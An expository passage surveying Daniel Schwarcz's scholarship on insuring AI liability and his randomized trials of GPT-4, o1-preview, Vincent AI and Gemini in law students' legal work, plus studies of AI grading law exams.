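In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff, a cybersecurity scholar at Tufts, applied these lessons to AI. If the law tried to make AI companies more careful by making them pay for more of the harm they cause, the companies would buy insurance against that liability, and insurers would then have a large say in which precautions they take. Schwarcz and Wolff gave several reasons to expect insurers to do this badly.

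Insurers need a record of past losses to set prices. For years, companies rarely had to report cyberattacks other than thefts of personal data, so most early policies covered little else. Even good records can go out of date quickly. A surge in ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled. AI losses may be even harder to track. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write malicious code, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved.

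Cyber insurers also have trouble telling careful companies from careless ones. They typically send long questionnaires, which can show that a company uses encryption but not whether the company set it up properly. A closer inspection costs money and annoys customers, who may go to a competitor that asks fewer questions. So most insurers base premiums mainly on a company's revenue or industry.

Two hypothetical AI companies have the same revenue and are in the same industry. One has a 4 percent chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, so its expected cost is $400,000. The other spends $150,000 a year on testing, which cuts the chance to 1 percent and the expected cost to $100,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart might charge each $250,000, leaving aside its expenses and profit. The testing saves $300,000 in expected losses, twice what it costs, but the company that pays for it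 gets no discount. Without insurance, it would have kept the whole saving. A deductible or fear of bad publicity would restore some of the incentive to test.

Insurers could require safeguards instead of rewarding them, but there is little agreement on which ones make AI safer. Insurers also cannot count on good results in some places to offset losses elsewhere, because many businesses use AI models from the same few developers, and one failure could produce claims from all of them at once. That makes insurers reluctant to sell large policies.

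Schwarcz and Wolff expected insurers to mostly help AI companies avoid paying for harm, for example by bringing in lawyers or demanding token precautions. They made an exception for risks that leave good records, such as crashes of self-driving cars. They welcomed California's 2025 AI safety law, which relies on reporting and caps fines at $1 million even for some disasters that kill more than 50 people. They favored requiring companies to report risks, incidents and safeguards so that governments and insurers could learn what works. They did not ask for compulsory audits or tests before release, and acknowledged that regulators would also struggle to choose the right safeguards.

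### Two defenses of insurance

Cristian Trout replied to Schwarcz and Wolff in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, so he has a stake in the debate. He says he finished the research before he joined and that the company did not fund it. He thanked Schwarcz for comments on the longer paper behind the reply, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025).

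Trout accepts that insurance must be compared with what companies would do without it, but thinks uninsured AI companies would take too little care. They are racing for a huge market, and each pays for its own safety research while its rivals share the benefits. A company with $1 billion also has little more financial reason to avoid causing $50 billion of harm than $2 billion, since either would bankrupt it. An insurer that covered several developers would gain from research that made them all safer.

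He also thinks Schwarcz and Wolff are too pessimistic about pricing. Insurers can have experts attack an AI system to find its weaknesses, which is far cheaper than testing a nuclear reactor to failure. Cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic protections, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. Even crude premiums have some use because they discourage reckless growth. If the companies in the example double their revenue, each pays about $500,000 instead of $250,000.

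The last point is right but limited, because the careful company pays the same extra amount as the careless one. Trout also notes that cyber insurance has become profitable, but this shows only that insurers charge enough overall, which they could do even if their customers stayed just as vulnerable. Continuous scanning is better evidence against Schwarcz and Wolff, who wrote that many insurers still rely on questionnaires, but Trout does not show how much scanning has reduced attacks.

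To insure against catastrophes, Trout wants AI companies to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. It would charge each member according to its risk, inspect them all and pay for shared safety research. He points to nuclear power, where insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation. That proved roughly right, whereas the estimate in a government report was one per 20,000. But nuclear insurers worked alongside government regulators, so their record supports adding insurance to regulation more than it supports replacing regulation. Trout himself wants the government to encourage the mutual and to require more openness from AI companies. He agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that insurers sometimes find it cheaper to pay lawyers than to prevent harm.

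Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued for compulsory liability insurance in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (July 2026). He was mainly criticizing proposals to let AI developers choose and pay licensed private auditors. Weil argued that such auditors would have a reason to go easy on their customers, while an insurer that did so would have to pay the claims. He would make insurance compulsory because a company has little reason to insure against losses that would bankrupt it anyway.

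Weil does not think insurers need a long record of losses. They insured satellites before any such record existed, and they can charge more when a developer's systems are hard to evaluate. Policies would last a year, and a major change, such as training a much more powerful model, would trigger a new assessment.

He expects competition to make prices accurate, whereas Schwarcz and Wolff saw it push cyber insurers toward lighter checks. Both can happen, because an insurer that underprices eventually loses money, but if serious losses are rare, it may win customers for years before it learns that its prices are too low. Compulsory insurance would stop companies from going without cover, but they could still choose the insurer that asks the fewest questions.

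Weil and Trout disagree about how useful insurers are in dealing with catastrophes. Trout thinks they are especially useful, because a large potential loss gives them a strong reason to study and prevent it. Weil concedes that premiums are unlikely to reflect the most extreme risks, since the insurer would go bankrupt too. He would add public oversight, make all the leading developers share the cost of a disaster that any one of them caused, and allow punitive damages for near misses. He still expects ordinary insurance to help, because precautions such as better security against model theft reduce both small and large risks.

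### What insurers did in 2026

So far, many insurers are trying to avoid AI risk. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies, and state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests by large insurers' subsidiaries, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Approval only permits an insurer to use an exclusion, so these figures do not measure how many businesses have lost cover.

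A few specialists sell AI cover. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Limits are at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in total, while Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds.

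This supports Schwarcz and Wolff's view that insurers cannot yet judge most AI risks. CSIS likewise explains that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist. Munich Re's evaluation is closer to what Trout hopes for, but it covers a single tool with a narrow purpose. Beazley, another insurer, asks customers how they govern AI before insuring them, which sounds a lot like the old cyber insurance questionnaire.

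The exclusions support Weil's case for compulsory insurance, since the market is not providing enough cover by itself. They also show that such a requirement would be hard to carry out, because if lawmakers required much more than $50 million of cover from each developer, they would first have to find someone willing to sell it.

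## Experiments on AI in legal work

Schwarcz's insurance scholarship draws mostly on contract texts, interviews and legal argument. He has studied AI in legal work mainly through experiments on law students, and the results have become more favorable to AI as the models have improved.

For his first test, Schwarcz worked with Jonathan Choi, Kristin Hickman and Amy Monahan, his co-author on health insurance, to have ChatGPT answer four real exams at Minnesota. *ChatGPT Goes to Law School* reports that it averaged a C+, a passing grade. The test did not measure whether using ChatGPT would help a lawyer.

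For *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (2023), Choi and Schwarcz gave law exams to students with and without GPT-4, then the best model available. GPT-4 helped on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays. Students at the bottom of the class gained a lot, while those at the top did worse with it. With the best prompts, GPT-4 alone scored higher than the average student who had its help. However, the two groups of students were imperfectly matched, a weakness that random assignment could fix.

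### The first randomized trial

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 that it describes as the first randomized controlled trial of AI help with legal analysis. The researchers randomly assigned 60 Minnesota students to two groups with similar first-semester grades. Students from a waiting list replaced the 22 who dropped out, and 59 finished.

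Each student watched about two hours of training videos on GPT-4 and then did four tasks that a junior lawyer might get. In order, they drafted a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit), a contract between a homeowner and a house painter, a page for an employee handbook on breaks for pumping breast milk, and a memo advising a client whether to put an allergen warning on a product. One group used GPT-4 for the complaint and the contract, the other for the handbook page and the memo.

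The researchers graded the work without knowing who had written it or who had used AI, and each task had a single grader. Students recorded their own time.

| Task | Grade without GPT-4 (out of 4.0) | Grade with GPT-4 | Minutes without | Minutes with | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | 161 | 122 | −24% |
| Contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | 70 | 48 | −32% |
| Employee handbook | 3.20 | 3.26 | 37 | 29 | −21% |
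| Client memo | 2.92 | 2.85 | 244 | 216 | −12% |

GPT-4 saved time on every task. It produced a statistically significant gain in quality only on the contract, equal to about two thirds of the difference between a B and a B+.

Weaker students again gained the most on tasks where AI helped. A student who did one grade point better than another on a different task could expect to do 0.66 points better on the complaint without GPT-4, but only 0.16 points better with it. Time savings were roughly the same for fast and slow workers. In a survey taken before they knew their grades, students correctly ranked the four tasks by how much GPT-4 had helped.

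The instructions probably affected the balance between speed and quality. Choi and colleagues paid everyone a flat $300 and told them to work as if for a client who wanted a small bill, stopping once the work was fit to show a supervisor. Students in that position may well use AI to finish early instead of polishing. The sample was also small, and everyone did the tasks in the same order, so tiredness could explain why GPT-4 helped less with the later ones, though the researchers thought this unlikely.

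### A reasoning model and a retrieval tool

The next trial used two newer tools. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem in steps before it answers. Vincent AI, from the legal research company vLex, used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it first retrieved legal sources and then based its answer on them, so a lawyer could check the answer against those sources.

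*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared both tools with using no AI. Sam Manning works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. The other authors were J.J. Prescott and Patrick Barry of Michigan, David Cleveland of Minnesota and Beverly Rich of the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The two law schools and two law firms paid for the study. One of the firms was Fredrikson & Byron, after which Schwarcz's chair is named. Schwarcz and colleagues disclosed that OpenAI and vLex gave free access to their tools but no money.

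The draft reported on 127 students from Minnesota and Michigan. Clio, which now sells Vincent, gives the number as 137 for the published version in *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* Each student did six tasks, two with each tool and two without AI, according to Needham's *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (2025). The researchers graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism.

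LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the draft's main figures. Both tools improved overall quality on four of the six tasks, o1-preview by about 10 to 28 percent and Vincent by 8 to 15 percent. They also cut the time spent on five tasks, by 12 to 28 percent for o1-preview and 14 to 37 percent for Vincent. Quality improved mostly in clarity, organization and professionalism, though o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis on three tasks.

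The published article reports productivity gains of 50 to 130 percent on five tasks, and the draft reported up to 140 percent for o1-preview. If productivity means quality per hour, o1-preview's largest quality gain and largest time saving would together give a gain of about 78 percent, even if both occurred on the same task. An average across students can be higher if a few finish very fast, so the time savings are safer to quote.

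Better work was not always more accurate, and the evidence on accuracy was mixed apart from a gain with o1-preview on a task about a single document. Work done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations, such as invented cases, compared with 3 in work done with Vincent. The draft abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering* said that Vincent's users produced roughly as many hallucinations as students without AI. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a later trial of a custom tool for reviewing debt collection cases, and describes the trial as possibly the first on a legal task to show clear gains in both speed and accuracy.

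The two studies had conflicting results on contracts. In 2023, GPT-4 clearly raised quality only on the contract task. In the newer trial, neither tool improved work on the contract task, a non-disclosure agreement. Each study included only one contract, so it's hard to generalize to transactional work.

Schwarcz relied on this trial when he warned cautious law firms in *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (Insurance Thought Leadership, 2026). He also said there that exams are the wrong benchmark for AI. Comparing lawyers with and without AI is a better benchmark, but his own evidence came from students.

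### Does early use of AI hurt later work?

Even lawyers who accept that AI makes work faster and better may worry, as Schwarcz did, that they will understand less of it. He and his Minnesota colleagues Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland and Allan Erbsen tested a short-term version of this worry in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, posted in April 2026. About 100 second- and third-year students took part in the fall of 2025, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

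The students did four linked tasks on servitudes over personal property, which are restrictions that stay with an object when it changes hands. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who had commented on a draft, sets out the sequence:

1. Students had 75 minutes to read five legal sources and write a memo that combined them into one statement of the rule. Half used Gemini and half worked without AI.
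2. Everyone had ten minutes for six multiple-choice questions, without AI or the sources.
3. Everyone had 60 minutes to write a second memo applying the rule to a client's problem, without AI but with their own first memo to hand.
4. Everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

The researchers told students in the AI group to upload the sources to Gemini and ask for a synthesis, then read the sources themselves, check the answer and ask follow-up questions. Schwarcz said in an American Arbitration Association podcast interview, *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, that this procedure was meant to resemble how a junior lawyer should use a commercial research tool.

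The team preregistered its main prediction. It expected the AI group to write better first memos but do worse on the second because those students would have absorbed less of the law.

As predicted, students with AI finished faster, and their work was 50 to 70 percent better, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. Contrary to the rest of the prediction, the AI group did no worse than the control group on the multiple-choice questions and wrote better second memos, even though neither group had AI by then.

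Schwarcz thinks the reason is clear, because the AI group's advantage on the second memo disappears once the researchers control for scores on the first. As a hypothetical example, suppose that students who score 60 on the first memo average 70 on the second, and those who score 80 average 78, whichever group they are in. If three quarters of the AI group and one quarter of the control group score 80 on the first memo, and the rest score 60, the AI group averages 76 on the second and the control group 72. Students with the same first score still average the same on the second memo in both groups.

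So the benefit seems to have come through the first memo. Schwarcz infers that AI helped students understand the law, and that they kept this understanding when they lost the tool. But they also still had the first memo, and a clearer statement of the rule in it could have helped them write a better second memo without understanding the law any better. Controlling for first-memo scores cannot separate the two explanations. The multiple-choice test is better evidence of understanding because students had nothing to consult. On that test, the researchers reported that AI had not reduced comprehension, which is a weaker claim than that AI improved it, and six questions can measure comprehension only roughly.

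The difference hardly matters for much office work, since lawyers keep their notes. It matters more for Schwarcz's hope that AI could make junior lawyers better in oral argument and client meetings. In Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, he said that using AI well "can also make you a better lawyer", which is a broad conclusion to draw from one assignment in a three-hour session.

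A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) offered another explanation, that 75 minutes was too short for the control group to absorb the sources. Schwarcz replied that the packet was only 12 pages, the memo needed only about 750 words, and a trial run had shown that the time was adequate. He also took the control group's average time of 69.46 minutes as a sign that students had enough time, but an average so close to the limit could equally mean that many ran out. His better argument was that the team expected the control group to come out ahead later, so it had every reason to give those students time to read properly. He conceded that nobody knew how the students had split their time between reading and writing.

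### Why strong drafts got worse

In the last task, revising with Gemini improved weak memos but tended to make strong ones worse, in many cases modestly. The team had expected it to improve everyone's memo, and the weaker ones most.

Schwarcz speculates that fatigue and haste were the cause. Students had been working under pressure for almost three hours and had 20 minutes left. He suspects that Gemini made small wording changes that blurred careful sentences, and that tired students accepted them because the meaning still seemed obvious to them. He said he had noticed the same thing in his own writing. The researchers did not measure fatigue or compare tired students with rested ones.

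The experiment also had no group that revised without AI. Scores for the best memos would probably have dropped somewhat anyway, because a very high score often reflects some luck with the grader, which may not recur the second time. It is therefore uncertain how much of the decline Gemini caused.

Still, the result does not seem to be due simply to a weak model. GPT-4 had helped weak students and hurt strong ones on exams, but o1-preview and Vincent helped strong students too, according to Schwarcz. The earlier pattern returned with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model than GPT-4. He thinks using AI to polish a carefully reasoned text may be risky in itself, at least when done in a hurry.

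University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Nicholas Bednar ’16, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen, and Daniel Schwarcz Co-Author* (2026) quotes the advice that the four professors drew from their findings. They recommend that lawyers use AI mainly where they can judge and explain the output, give it narrow parts of a project instead of whole assignments, and avoid relying on it when they are exhausted or severely short of time. This is sensible, but the trial did not test it directly. For instance, no participant gave Gemini a whole assignment, so there was nothing to compare the narrow tasks with.

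### AI as a grader

Schwarcz has also tested AI at grading law exams. *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026), which he wrote with five co-authors including Eric Posner, compared grades from OpenAI's GPT-5 with professors' grades on exams in four subjects at leading American law schools. When the model had a detailed rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain and what each part is worth, its grades correlated with the professors' at up to 0.93, where 1 is the maximum.

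That is a close match, but correlation only measures whether two sets of grades rise and fall together. A model that graded every exam ten points lower than the professor did would still have a correlation of 1. Such a gap matters little when a school grades on a curve, but it could change who passes when there is a fixed pass mark.

A high correlation also doesn't show whose grades are right. Schwarcz cautioned that where the two differed, the AI grades might have been the more accurate ones, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Daniel Schwarcz Quoted in Reuters About AI’s Ability to Grade*. Professors' grades can be unreliable. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of only 0.58, against 0.96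 for the average of all 17. The 0.58 is a different statistic from the 0.93, so the two don't show that GPT-5 grades better than a professor, but the low reliability of one professor's grades makes matching them a modest test.

Schwarcz advises professors to grade first and then use AI to look for discrepancies, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Daniel Schwarcz Interviewed by All AI News About Use of AI*. The order matters because graders drift toward a grade they have already seen, as Nagl notes. According to Nagl's survey, the evidence supports using AI to give feedback and assist examiners, but not to replace them where credit is at stake.

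Feedback may be the more important use for Schwarcz, who has long pressed law schools to give first-year students more comments on their work. In Leiter Reports' *AI grades law school exams about as well as human law professors* (2025), he suggested that AI grading might satisfy a new accreditation rule requiring such feedback. He saw no contradiction in using AI to grade exams while barring students from using it to take them, because an exam is supposed to show the student's own reasoning, while grading only has to be reliable and consistent. One reader objected that professors learn from grading what their students failed to understand. Schwarcz's advice that professors grade exams themselves before using AI would preserve that benefit but would save them no time.

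### Students, lawyers and the first-year ban

Schwarcz acknowledges that his trials' subjects are students, whom he considers decent stand-ins for lawyers in their first year or two. He would like to test experienced lawyers, but he cannot afford to pay a hundred of them for three hours. He predicts that they would benefit more from AI, because senior lawyers already spend much of their time judging other people's drafts.

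The tasks are also more clearly set up than real assignments, in which a partner rarely supplies the sources and explains how to use AI. The models quickly become outdated. Google released a newer Gemini model before the April 2026 paper appeared, and Schwarcz told the American Arbitration Association that such studies provide baselines and do not show the technology's current state.

Schwarcz considers the lack of long-term evidence the biggest gap in the research. None of the trials can show whether someone who relies on AI for years loses legal skills or never develops them, which is the risk he considers greatest. He added, a little cynically by his own account, that many law firms do not care about their lawyers' long-term development.

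This is why he bans AI in his first-year classes and gives closed-book exams without access to it. He argues that first-year students must learn to spot ambiguity and test a rule against hypothetical cases before they can properly question an AI system's answers. He wants schools to teach AI use and have students practice it in the second and third years. The ban is compatible with his experiment, whose subjects had all finished their first year, but he admits he has no data to support the ban.

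Schwarcz is confident that AI will fundamentally transform legal practice but much less sure how. On the Between the Briefs podcast *Questioning Everything We Think We Know About AI in Law*, he expected AI to take the lead in work such as drafting wills, with a person checking the result, while people remain essential for counseling clients and talking to judges. He also thought that highly valued legal technology companies such as Harvey and Legora would face pressure from cheaper alternatives. His own trial offers some support for that view, because o1-preview, a general-purpose model, improved students' work more than the specialized tool Vincent did, although its output also contained more fabrications.
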